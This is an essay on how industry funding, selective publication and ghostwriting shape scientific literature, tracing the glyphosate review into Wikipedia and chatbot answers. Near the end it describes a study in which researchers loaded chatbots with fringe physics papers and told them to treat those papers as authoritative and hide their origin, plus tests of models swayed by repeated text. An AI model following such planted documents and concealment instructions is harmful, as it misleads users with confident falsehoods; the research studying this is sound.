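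The figure for ten separate studies is generous, because it assumes that the company decides afresh each time whether to be honest. Suppose instead that it decides once, with the same 80% chance that it will report "safe" all ten times whatever the studies find. The ratio for ten unanimous reports is only about 1.01, less than for a single report, because ten favourable results in a row make it more likely that the company would have published nothing else.

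The company would report that its dye is *unsafe* with probability 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 if the dye were safe and 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 if it were not. The ratio is again 3, this time in favour of the dye being unsafe, so the unwelcome report counts as much as an independent one. This is true only if the company had nothing to gain from the result. A company might be happy to find a problem with an old product if it has a more profitable replacement ready.

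### How true reports can mislead

A company can weaken the evidence in much the same way even if every study it publishes is honest. Suppose it runs up to five sound studies of the dye, stops at the first with a "safe" result, and publishes only that one. It will have something to publish with probability 0.999 if the dye is safe and 0.76 if it is not, so the ratio is about 1.3. A reader who saw only the published study would find nothing wrong with it and give it a ratio of 3.

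*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses computer simulations to study how such selection affects public belief. In its model, scientists choose between two treatments. They know that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, working 55% of the time in some versions, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Each starts with a random degree of confidence that B is better and uses whichever treatment seems better. Those who use B share their results with colleagues, and everyone who hears the results updates their confidence by Bayes' rule.

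The model also contains policy makers, who start out sceptical of B, run no tests and listen to some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every scientist's results and shows the policy makers only those in which B did badly. Every result is real, and the propagandist has no contact with the scientists. Yet under many of the conditions Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists became more than 99% confident of the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the opposite.

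The propagandist succeeds because chance produces misleading results even in honest research. If B works 55% of the time, a test on ten patients has about a 26% chance of fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists testing B would produce about five such results per round. With 1,000 patients per test, the chance of a misleading result falls below one in a thousand, so the propagandist would have almost nothing to pass on.

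Weatherall and colleagues describe the average outcome as a tug of war. If *B* is a policy maker's confidence in the better treatment at time *t*, then

*B*(*t* + 1) = *Y*<sub>P</sub> × *Y*<sub>S</sub> × *B*(*t*)

where *Y*<sub>P</sub> is the propagandist's effect, always below 1, and *Y*<sub>S</sub> is the scientists' effect, always above 1. If their product is below 1, confidence in the truth falls. Both effects change as beliefs change, so the formula is an approximation, but it shows why a long scientific debate can be harmful. When the propagandist is winning, every extra round of research drags policy makers further from the truth.

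Policy makers did better when B had a larger advantage, when studies were bigger and when they listened to more scientists. Adding scientists to the field did not reliably help if each policy maker still listened to the same number, because the additional scientists produced more flukes for the propagandist to pass on.

In another version of the model, the propagandist runs studies and publishes only those that favour A. The best strategy is to make each study as small as possible. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient studies and publish the 450 or so in which B failed, whereas one large study would almost certainly favour B. But Weatherall and colleagues conclude that passing on other people's results is often more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

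In Weatherall and colleagues' model, policy makers could receive the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist, and count it twice. When the researchers removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, particularly over policy makers who listened to many scientists. Recognising copies therefore helps, but a set of separate studies can still be a biased selection.

The policy makers in the model also take whatever the propagandist sends at face value, whereas a reader who knew about the selection could allow for it. Weatherall and colleagues suggest this as a defence, but they caution that some reasonable-looking rules for distrusting sources can leave a community permanently divided. The model shows that selection could have delayed action on smoking, but the case that it did depends on the historical record.

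In all these versions, the company doesn't control which methods and topics the scientists choose. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by industrial selection*, examined what happens when a company chooses which scientists to fund. They argue from medical history and a formal model that industry money can bias a whole field without corrupting anyone in it, provided only that scientists use different methods and the field rewards success.

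One of their cases concerns drugs meant to prevent heart failure. Some researchers judged the drugs by whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, and by that measure the drugs worked very well. Others later counted deaths and found that the drugs made patients substantially more likely to die. Industry had funded research that used the heartbeat measure. A company can influence a field this way without asking anyone to change a result, by funding researchers who already prefer the measure that favors its drug. Those researchers can then run bigger studies, publish more and train more students, who go on to use the same measure.

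A reader would do better to ask what the studies measured than to check individual scientists' integrity or discount their reports for dishonesty, because neither of those steps would reveal this kind of bias. The trials were good evidence that the drugs steadied the heartbeat but poor evidence that they saved lives, and that would still have been so if a charity had funded the trials.

Public funding does not automatically correct the bias, and Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding can make it worse without further restrictions. This is presumably because a funder that rewards past success will favour scientists whose success industry has already funded. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023) tested industrial selection with a model in which the funder learns by trial and error, and consider allocating research money at random as a remedy. In *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*,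 Beyermann (2025) points to drug approval requirements as another limit on industrial selection, since they narrow the range of methods a company can choose from. That protection is weaker in fields without such rules, which include most of nutrition and psychology.

There is some evidence of selection outside medicine. Social media researchers depend on the companies they study for much of their data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) examined prominent studies in the field and reported that those with industry ties were skewed towards particular topics.

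### When agreement indicates knowledge

Readers more often hear that experts agree than assess individual studies, so they have to decide how much to trust that agreement. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that people should defer to a consensus only when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it. Experts can also agree by luck, because something has misled them all, or because they have decided to present a united front.

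Miller gives examples of agreement that was not based on knowledge. In 1956, leading American geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses by signing a joint report on atomic radiation. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they did not think the public could cope with uncertainty. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers and resisted evidence that bacteria were responsible. Several unrelated pressures supported the mistake. An influential paper had supposedly refuted the bacterial theory, physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little reason to promote a theory that would replace years of antacids with one course of antibiotics.

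Miller therefore proposes three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation of a consensus. *Social calibration* means that the experts share standards of evidence and basic assumptions, so they are agreeing about the same thing. *Apparent consilience of evidence* means that the agreement rests on varied lines of evidence that seem to fit together, and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary findings. *Social diversity* means that the people who agree have different backgrounds and interests. Each condition is a matter of degree, and none requires unanimity, so a few dissenters do not undo the consensus that HIV causes AIDS.

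Miller treats diversity as separate from the variety of evidence, and defends this by imagining a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. Population studies find no link, chemical studies suggest that smoke becomes less harmful in open air, and the studies share no obvious flaw. Then it emerges that tobacco companies supported all of them. The evidence is as varied as before, but the companies' influence now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. As with the food dye, this discovery removes a reason to think passive smoking is harmless, but it would take other evidence to show that it is harmful.

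The consensus that smoking causes lung cancer meets Miller's conditions well. Several kinds of evidence support it, and even a cigarette maker's chemist privately reported support for it. The widespread agreement that people repress memories does badly on one of those conditions, social calibration, because the people who agree mean different things by "repression."

The diversity condition is the hardest to apply. Miller would want a consensus about passive smoking to include researchers with different financial ties. Taken literally, this condition would let the tobacco industry weaken any consensus against it by paying a few scientists to disagree. Miller's allowance for marginal dissent partly addresses this problem. It also seems reasonable to ask for diversity among the people who accept a finding, but not to give every interested party a veto.

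Miller also qualifies the rule that repeating a claim adds no support for it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had argued that a guru's followers add no weight to the guru's opinion if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. Miller accepts this but points out that scientists who rely on one another's results often reach better conclusions than they would alone, because they criticise those results and divide up the work. A hundred researchers who have examined the same trial give its finding more support than a hundred web pages that copied its press release, but less than a hundred trials would.

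### Measured funding effects

The 80% in the dye example was invented. To estimate real funding effects, researchers usually collect published studies on a question, sort them by sponsor and compare how often each group reaches conclusions that suit the industry. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* counts hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s. These four differ widely in their results:

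| Conclusion that suits the industry | With industry funding or ties | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews: passive smoking is not harmful | 29 of 31 (94%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |
| Reviews: no established link between sugary drinks and weight gain | 5 of 6 (83%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Reviews: favourable to artificially sweetened drinks | 18 of 22 (82%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Trials: favourable to additives in infant formula | 32 of 40 (80%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |

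Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero published the passive-smoking comparison in 1998, using 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Bero told the National Academies workshop that they also considered each review's topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, and that only the sponsor was associated with the conclusion. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with tobacco ties were "88 times more likely" to find passive smoking harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which grows very large when one group is nearly unanimous. The share of reviews finding passive smoking harmless was about seven times as high among authors with tobacco ties, at 94% compared with 13% among the others. Three-quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so most readers could not have taken the funding into account.

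*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Reporting Bias* (Bes-Rastrollo, Schulze and colleagues, 2013) compared systematic reviews of sugary drinks and weight gain. Two researchers who did not know about the funding classified 18 conclusions from 17 reviews. Reviews with ties to food companies were five times as likely to find no established link, although with so few reviews the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 19. The one review with industry ties that did support a link had funding from the Institute for Public Health and Water Research, whose name suggests an interest in people drinking water. If so, that review's conclusion also suited its sponsor.

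If sponsored and independent reviews reach different conclusions, at least one group is biased, but the difference doesn't show which. Bes-Rastrollo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test which conclusion was correct, and that independent researchers may have prejudices against sugary drinks. They blame industry mainly because of evidence from outside the comparison, including the two largest and best trials in children, which supported a link. Without such evidence, the difference would be a reason to examine both groups more closely.

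The figures on artificial sweeteners come from Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2020), a *Correction* to their earlier paper, which printed the last ratio as 4 of 9 instead of 1 of 9. The infant-formula trials seem to be an exception, since *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But only eleven of the 67 trials had clearly independent funding (another sixteen had no funding or did not make their funding clear). The sponsored trials were still about 1.26 times as likely to be favourable, and a sample this small could easily fail to confirm a real difference of that size.

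The largest body of evidence, on drugs and medical devices, shows a difference of almost exactly the same size. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for the Cochrane Collaboration, combined 75 papers that together compared more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to favour the product. If 50 of every 100 independent trials favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

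Lundh and colleagues concluded that trials' scores on the standard checks for bias, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting, could not account for the difference. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* (Seehusen and Koren, 2013) summarises an earlier version of the Cochrane review, in which five of the nine papers on this question found that sponsored trials did better on such checks. The checks don't cover a trial that compares a drug with a weak rival, or one that the company never published. The conclusions of sponsored papers were also less likely to match the papers' own results.

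An innocent explanation for part of the gap may be that companies pay for trials of products that already look promising. This may also help explain why *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone. But it can't easily explain the pattern Seehusen and Koren report in trials comparing two companies' drugs, which were more than four times as likely to favour a drug when its own maker paid as when the rival's maker did. The two drugs can't each be better than the other unless the sponsors chose different doses or patients, which would itself be a way of influencing the result.

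*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) pooled eight studies covering 2,725 trials and found no significant overall difference in reported benefits between commercially funded trials and others. But trials at high risk of funder influence, for example over the design or analysis, exaggerated effects by 12% on average, with a plausible range of 3% to 21%.

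The 12% comes from a subgroup analysis that Nejstgaard and colleagues planned in advance but say needs confirmation. If it is confirmed, readers should care more about who controlled a trial than about who paid for it. It also suggests that sponsors get favourable results more by choosing what to compare and what to publish than by inflating the numbers, which would reconcile this figure with the larger Cochrane ones.

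### From an average to a single study

These averages can't show that any particular study is biased. Of every 100 industry-sponsored trials, 64 were favourable. Even if sponsorship caused the whole difference, 50 of those 64 would have been favourable anyway, and the average doesn't identify the other 14. Someone who dismissed all 64 would be wrong about most of them.

The averages do help to set a starting point, which should differ between fields. In the dye example's terms, favourable trials would rise from 50 to 64 if, in about 27% of cases, companies published a favourable result whatever the trial found. A favourable report would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, compared with 3 for an independent study, so a sponsored drug trial would still be useful evidence. For the passive-smoking reviews, the same calculation gives about 93% and a ratio of 1.04, which makes a tobacco-funded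 review almost worthless as evidence of safety. These estimates are rough because they use the dye example's error rates and assume that sponsored and independent researchers were studying equally promising questions.

Reviews probably show larger funding effects than trials because reviewers have more freedom. Someone reviewing the evidence on sugary drinks chooses which studies to include and how much uncertainty to accept, while a drug trial has to follow a protocol that regulators may inspect. The industries also differ. A drug company sells some products that work, and honest trials of those will favour it, whereas a cigarette company could not expect honest reviews of passive smoking to do the same.

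A reader should then adjust this starting point based on the details of the individual study. A published protocol shows whether the researchers changed their main outcome after seeing the data. Bero described internal documents showing that a company had done this in some trials of the drug gabapentin and left others unpublished. It also matters whether the comparison was fair, whether the researchers controlled the data and whether the conclusions follow from the results. A reader who can check more of these details has less reason to rely on the sponsor's identity. It hardly matters who paid for the first study if several unconnected teams repeat the finding.

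### Interests other than money

Nobody has comparable figures for most of the interests in the recovered memory dispute. *Understanding "interests"* notes that researchers have studied non-financial conflicts much less than financial ones, though it reports growing evidence that they cause problems. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* suggests this is partly because such interests are harder to define and track. Unlike a payment, a therapist's loyalty to patients or a researcher's attachment to a theory has no date or amount.

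Bero doubts that non-financial interests deserve much attention. She told the National Academies workshop that there was no evidence that being a vegetarian biases nutrition research more than company money does, and that she treats papers stressing non-financial interests as a warning sign of industry involvement. She is right that there is better evidence for bias from money. But she is judging those papers by their suspected origin, which justifies checking who paid for them but is a poor reason to reject their arguments. Few people have tried to measure the effect of non-financial interests, so the lack of measurements doesn't show that it is small.

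Battista and colleagues came closest to measuring how interest affects findings in the memory dispute. They counted papers and found that those in clinical psychology journals favoured repressed memory far more often than those in experimental psychology journals. This resembles a funding effect, except that the interest would be professional rather than financial. But the two groups may disagree partly because they have seen different evidence, since clinicians see patients whom experimenters never meet but can't run the experimenters' controlled tests. Nobody has separated that explanation from professional interest, and there is no figure for how far to lower confidence in either side's findings.

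Readers can keep their confidence in a finding that goes against its source's interests. Chris Brewin, who has spent years defending recovered memories against sceptics, says the evidence does not support unconscious repression. Elizabeth Loftus, who has testified for hundreds of defendants, served on a panel that agreed people can remember abuse they had long forgotten. Neither had an obvious reason to make the concession except that the evidence seemed to require it.

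## How does a shaped literature reach a language model's answers?

Readers can discount a sponsored finding only if they know about the sponsor, and that information is often lost as a claim passes from a journal to government guidance, an encyclopedia and eventually a chatbot. One unusually well-documented case is a review of glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup, published in 2000 in the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology*. Its named authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. They concluded that under expected conditions of use, Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans".

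### Who wrote the glyphosate review

The review's acknowledgments thanked Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to its exposure estimates and for many discussions, and named staff who had given scientific support. The acknowledgments did not state that anyone at Monsanto had drafted the text.

In 2017 a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a group of blood cancers, made some of Monsanto's internal emails public. In one from 2015, the executive William Heydens discussed producing a new paper with outside scientists. According to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), he proposed saving money by having Monsanto do the writing, while the outsiders "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

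This is strong evidence, because Heydens was one of the Monsanto staff named in the review and had no obvious reason to mislead a colleague. But it is a single remark made fifteen years later, and "so to speak" makes it somewhat ambiguous. In another email, quoted by AFP, a Monsanto scientist asked whether "the team of people" who worked on the review and another study could have Roundup polo shirts. This email confirms that a company team worked on the review, but not how much of it they wrote.

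Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that Monsanto's involvement did not amount to authorship and that the acknowledgments disclosed it. New York Medical College investigated in 2017 and reported "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against ghostwritten papers. The most detailed study of the emails, *The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023), covered three reviews and a five-article journal supplement. It found clear evidence in only two cases that non-authors had drafted the manuscript. More often, Monsanto controlled the content in subtler ways, and the published credits understated its role.

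Bayer is right that an attentive reader in 2000 could see that Monsanto had helped. But if Heydens's account is accurate, the company did most of the writing, which the reader could not have seen.

### From the journal to Wikipedia

In 2025, Alexander Kaurov, a researcher at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, published a study of what happened to the review after publication. They summarise the study in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate*. The review is among the most cited 0.1% of academic publications on glyphosate, and the vast majority of papers citing it don't mention its questionable origins.

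Government documents cite the review too. In 2011 the Canadian Forest Service relied on it to answer a question about glyphosate and cancer, and told readers that such reviews by "highly qualified professional toxicologists" were the most credible sources. Its staff could not have known about emails that came out six years later. Health New Zealand had less excuse when it cited the review in 2024 guidelines for public health officers. But Kaurov said in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years* that the guidelines used it to support the claim that short-term exposure to glyphosate does little harm. That is a separate question from whether glyphosate causes cancer, so a count of uncritical citations overstates how often the review affected the cancer debate.

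On 1 December 2024, three English Wikipedia articles about Roundup and related products cited the review. Several editors had tried to remove the citation or add a note about ghostwriting, but others generally reversed their changes. Those who kept it argued that the review had passed peer review, that nobody had retracted it, and that court emails could be "cherry-picked". Passing peer review at this journal was weak evidence that a paper was reliable. Kaurov and Oreskes cite an analysis of the journal's papers on tobacco and nicotine from 2013 to 2015, which found that 96% had authors with tobacco industry ties and that none reached a negative conclusion.

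Wikipedia's own newsletter published a critical review of Kaurov and Oreskes's study. In *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?*, the contributor e_mln_e replied that the 2000 paper had disclosed Monsanto's funding, whereas Kaurov and Oreskes say its authors disclosed no conflicts of interest. The contributor also asked why an article should mention the ghostwriting allegation but leave out the European Food Safety Authority's (EFSA) response. EFSA had said that its experts relied mainly on the original studies and raw data, so ghostwritten reviews would not change its conclusions.

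The newsletter's best argument is that Wikipedia editors use the same medical sourcing rules to keep out weak claims about vaccines and painkillers, so an exception for glyphosate could be hard to limit to that topic. Still, a note that a company said in its emails that it had written a paper is a claim about the paper's history, and needs different evidence from a claim that glyphosate causes cancer. An article could have included both that note and EFSA's response.

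### The retraction and the campaign to reverse it

Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review in July 2025, and it did so that November. Martin van den Berg, one of its two editors-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that this was the first complaint to reach him directly and that the journal could have acted as early as 2017. Most of his reasons for the retraction were that Monsanto employees appeared to have co-written the review. He also objected that it had relied on unpublished Monsanto studies of cancer when other studies existed. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, he noted that some authors might have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto.

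The dispute then spread to two more papers that support glyphosate's safety. *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis was examining a 2013 review by Larry Kier and David Kirkland and a 2015 review led by Helmut Greim. In his email, Heydens had suggested adding Greim and either Kier or Kirkland as authors of the new paper. Kirkland says that his review "was not ghostwritten", and one of Greim's co-authors stands by the 2015 review. Greim's paper listed a Monsanto employee as an author, a warning that readers of the 2000 review did not get.

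In July 2026, 66 researchers called on the journal to reverse the retraction. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific flaw. They say that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, that the 2000 review disclosed this limit, and that later assessments that included them reached similar conclusions. They also complain that van den Berg did not mention the college's inquiry and apparently never contacted the Monsanto scientists named in the review. Van den Berg has refused to reverse the decision.

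The letter is right that no one has pointed to a false statement in the review that would overturn its conclusion. But the later assessments the letter lists are less independent than they look. One is a 2015 paper by Greim, who signed the letter. Another is a 2016 report by expert panels, with Williams as first author. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a search tool for industry archives, notes that a paper from the same panels needed a correction two years later to disclose that Heydens had reviewed its first draft. Kaurov, Oreskes and a colleague called the letter an "editorial that defends a ghostwritten paper by citing additional ghostwritten papers". That summary is unfair, because the letter also cites regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan.

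Both sides have interests. Bayer faced about 65,000 lawsuits over Roundup in February 2026, when it proposed a $7.25 billion settlement, according to WDET's *How a fake study shaped 25 years of pesticide policy* (2026). Christopher Borgert, who organised the letter, has consulted for Monsanto and Bayer. Asked in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026) whether glyphosate harms farm workers and consumers, he said he had not looked into it himself. On the other side, the Rockefeller Family Fund, which the letter links to litigation campaigns against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's work. Jason MacLean, a colleague who joined them in answering the letter, has been an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate.

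### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

Retracting a paper over undisclosed authorship removes one piece of evidence that glyphosate is safe, as learning of the sponsor did in the food dye example. It does not change the other evidence or show that glyphosate is harmful. Van den Berg takes no position in the notice on whether glyphosate causes cancer.

Official bodies still disagree about glyphosate. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) maintains that it is unlikely to cause cancer in humans, although a federal appeals court ordered the agency to reconsider an earlier version of that finding. Regulators in the European Union, Canada and Japan have also concluded that people can use glyphosate safely.

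IARC asks whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while most regulators ask how likely it is to do so at the doses people encounter. This explains only part of the disagreement, because the European Chemicals Agency also classifies substances by the harm they can cause, and it declined to list glyphosate as a carcinogen in 2017 and again in 2022. The evidence also differs, because IARC relies on publicly available research, while regulators add unpublished studies that manufacturers submit. EFSA's assessment therefore still relied on industry data, although it was independent of the 2000 review.

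Some researchers hold positions between the two. Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, told the Science Media Centre that glyphosate is a likely human carcinogen, but that the risk from residues in food is negligible and the risk to agricultural workers is considerably greater. Shaw also gave IARC's category as "possibly carcinogenic", a weaker grade than IARC's actual one, and Retraction Watch made the same mistake in its report on the retraction. A model may learn such mistakes.

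### What models learn about retracted papers

Hundreds of publications cite the review, so its conclusion probably appears many times in the papers and web pages used to train a model, and the emails appear less often. This is an inference, because nobody has traced a chatbot's answer about glyphosate back to the review. Direct evidence comes from tests on other retracted papers.

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 well-known papers that had been retracted or questioned, and asked it to judge each paper's quality 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true. It answered positively about two-thirds of the time, including for at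 least one claim shown to be false more than a decade earlier.

Other research may have supported some of those claims, so a positive answer wasn't always wrong. The first test was also indirect, since nobody had asked the model about retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) directly asked three models without web search whether papers had been retracted. He used 161 prominent papers retracted before October 2023, early enough that news of the retractions could have reached the models' training data. The models classified the papers as not retracted in 82%, 84% and 88% of cases.

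The models had learned something about the retractions. All three correctly identified the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses would be expected to agree on fewer than one. When Thelwall supplied the full texts of other articles, only about 0.1% of the models' usable answers wrongly called a paper retracted. But their explanations for a "no" often cited the lack of any sign of retraction in the title and abstract, as if they had checked only that text. Their explanations of why a paper had been retracted were usually wrong.

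These results make it likely that models repeat claims from papers without accounting for what later happened to those papers. The glyphosate review was not retracted until eight years after the emails came out, so during that time there was no retraction for a model to learn. Even a model that could identify every retracted paper might not help someone who asks whether Roundup is safe, because a retraction applies to a paper and the person asking has probably never heard of Williams, Kroes and Munro.

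### Summaries and citations without the warning

Wikipedia is a plausible route from the review to a model's answers. Developers train models on Wikipedia, as the published sources for OLMo 2 confirm. The edit histories of its articles show that notes about the review's origins were removed, so a model that learned about the review from those articles would have missed the most important fact about its authorship. But the articles could have cited regulators for much the same conclusion, so the missing notes may have had little effect on what models tell people about glyphosate's safety.

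Citations carry claims in a similar way. Earlier research summarised by Thelwall and colleagues found that a paper usually gets fewer new citations after it is retracted, but still gets some, and most of these are positive. Policy documents also keep citing retracted work, though less often. Papers that cited the glyphosate review before 2025 will usually stay unchanged, because journals rarely correct every article that relied on a retracted one.

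The persistence of these citations is well established, but how much they add to a model's confidence is less certain. Experiments on repetition suggest that how often a model is exposed to a claim can matter, but none has measured the effect of this review's citations.

### Retrieval and retracted papers

Web search should help a chatbot recognize retracted papers, since it could find a retraction notice in seconds. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free AI tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why.

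| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in the overview or list without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools at the bottom are the ones sold specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools may search fixed databases that miss later retractions, but they could not establish the cause. The scoring was also strict, and a tool got no credit for calling a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that the journal had retracted it. Developers have since replaced several of these versions, so the figures are a poor guide to how current chatbots perform.

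*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three chatbots with 93 questions, each based on a retracted paper about stem cells. ChatGPT 4o based its answer on a retracted paper 74 times, Grok 3 did so 53 times, and DeepSeek did so once. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question. A chatbot can't misuse a paper it doesn't find, so DeepSeek's low count doesn't show that it was the most careful.

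AI tools do present retracted papers without warning, and search ranking is a reasonable but unproven explanation. Search systems generally favour documents that match the words of a question, and many also favour popular or highly cited ones. The glyphosate review ranks well on both measures, and neither falls when a court releases an email that casts doubt on the review. A system can check for such problems separately. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) found in *Distributed Denial of Science* that AI research agents often relied on unreliable data they had retrieved, and that checking where the data came from stopped it from corrupting their conclusions.

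### When someone else chooses the documents

People can also build a chatbot around documents they choose. For *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026), Collins, Grote and colleagues built two such chatbots with GPT-5.1, using a standard ChatGPT feature that requires no retraining. One dealt with gravitational waves, ripples in spacetime first detected in 2015. The other dealt with the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism and whose value no accepted theory explains. Physicists on the team gave each chatbot ten papers from viXra, an online archive that hosts work outside the scientific mainstream.

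They then asked the altered chatbots and ordinary ChatGPT the same eleven questions, and two experts marked the answers out of ten for correctness. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the altered chatbots mostly scored between 0 and 2. For example, the gravitational-wave chatbot accepted that detectors had recorded real signals but denied that these were ripples in spacetime. The answers were fluent and detailed, and the team's non-physicists said they could not have told which were wrong without help.

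The team also instructed the chatbots to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream physics, and not to give references that led back to viXra. The team did not report a test with the papers alone, so the experiment can't show how much the papers contributed by themselves. It does show that documents and instructions together can override what a model learned in training, even on a subject where its ordinary answers are good. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each subject.

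One answer also shows how a small selection can look like a consensus. Asked whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine-structure constant, the altered chatbot said yes and called this the consistent view "across the literature". That literature was ten papers the team had uploaded. They gave various explanations, including the packing of spheres, knots in spacetime, chaos theory and the golden ratio, and their only shared claim was that some explanation existed. Someone who came across the chatbot would not have seen the list of papers or the instructions.

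## Can language models weigh sources by their independence and interests?

The altered physics chatbots relied on whatever papers their builders uploaded. A more careful system would detect when ten documents repeat one claim, or when a company paid for a study that found no harm from its product, and would give those documents less weight. In 2026, several research teams tested whether language models do this.

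Earlier work had mostly ignored who supplied the evidence. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) notes that when Wan and colleagues studied what evidence convinces models in 2024, they examined its relevance and style but not its source. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) did vary the source, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o evidence from either a reputable authority or someone like an anonymous poster. The reputable source raised the models' stated confidence but did not always make their answers more accurate.

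### Reputation against repetition

Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models, all small or medium-sized by current standards. Each model read two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as a person's nationality, and had to choose between them. The people, companies and buildings were fictional, so no model could have learned the answer in training.

The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave to answer A when neither table had a source. They then attributed A to one source and B to another, and measured the change:

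source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If attributing claim A to a government agency and the conflicting claim B to a stranger raises the probability that a model chooses A from 50% to 65%, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Schuster's team averaged this preference over 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims and showed each pair in both orders, since models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

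Government agencies ranked highest overall, then newspapers, then named individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to either kind of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

This ranking is reasonable for birth dates and budgets, but it offers little protection against an interested party whose claims appear in official documents. A model that favors government pages would have given the glyphosate review more weight once the Canadian Forest Service had cited it. Schuster and colleagues caution that lobbyists can capture institutions.

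The preference for institutions was also easy to overturn. The researchers set one government table against a claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift | Side that models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points | Social media |
| The same table twice, from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
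| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points | Government |

A second user who posts the same table may be an independent source or may have copied the first. One user who posts the table twice is still one source, yet this influenced the models almost as much as two users each posting it. Listing both users above a single table had little effect. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it.

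Schuster's team tried telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking. They then retrained one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer the same way when a table appeared twice as it originally had when the table appeared once. In tests that set a government source against a table with no source, this retraining, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept most of its original preference for the government source, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5.

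The training used newspapers and named individuals as sources, and the improvement carried over to government agencies and social media users, so the model had learned something more general than a list of trusted sources. But the repeated tables were identical, so a simple program could have deleted them. Companies and campaigners more often spread a claim by having many people reword it, and Schuster and colleagues do not know whether their method would work on reworded claims.

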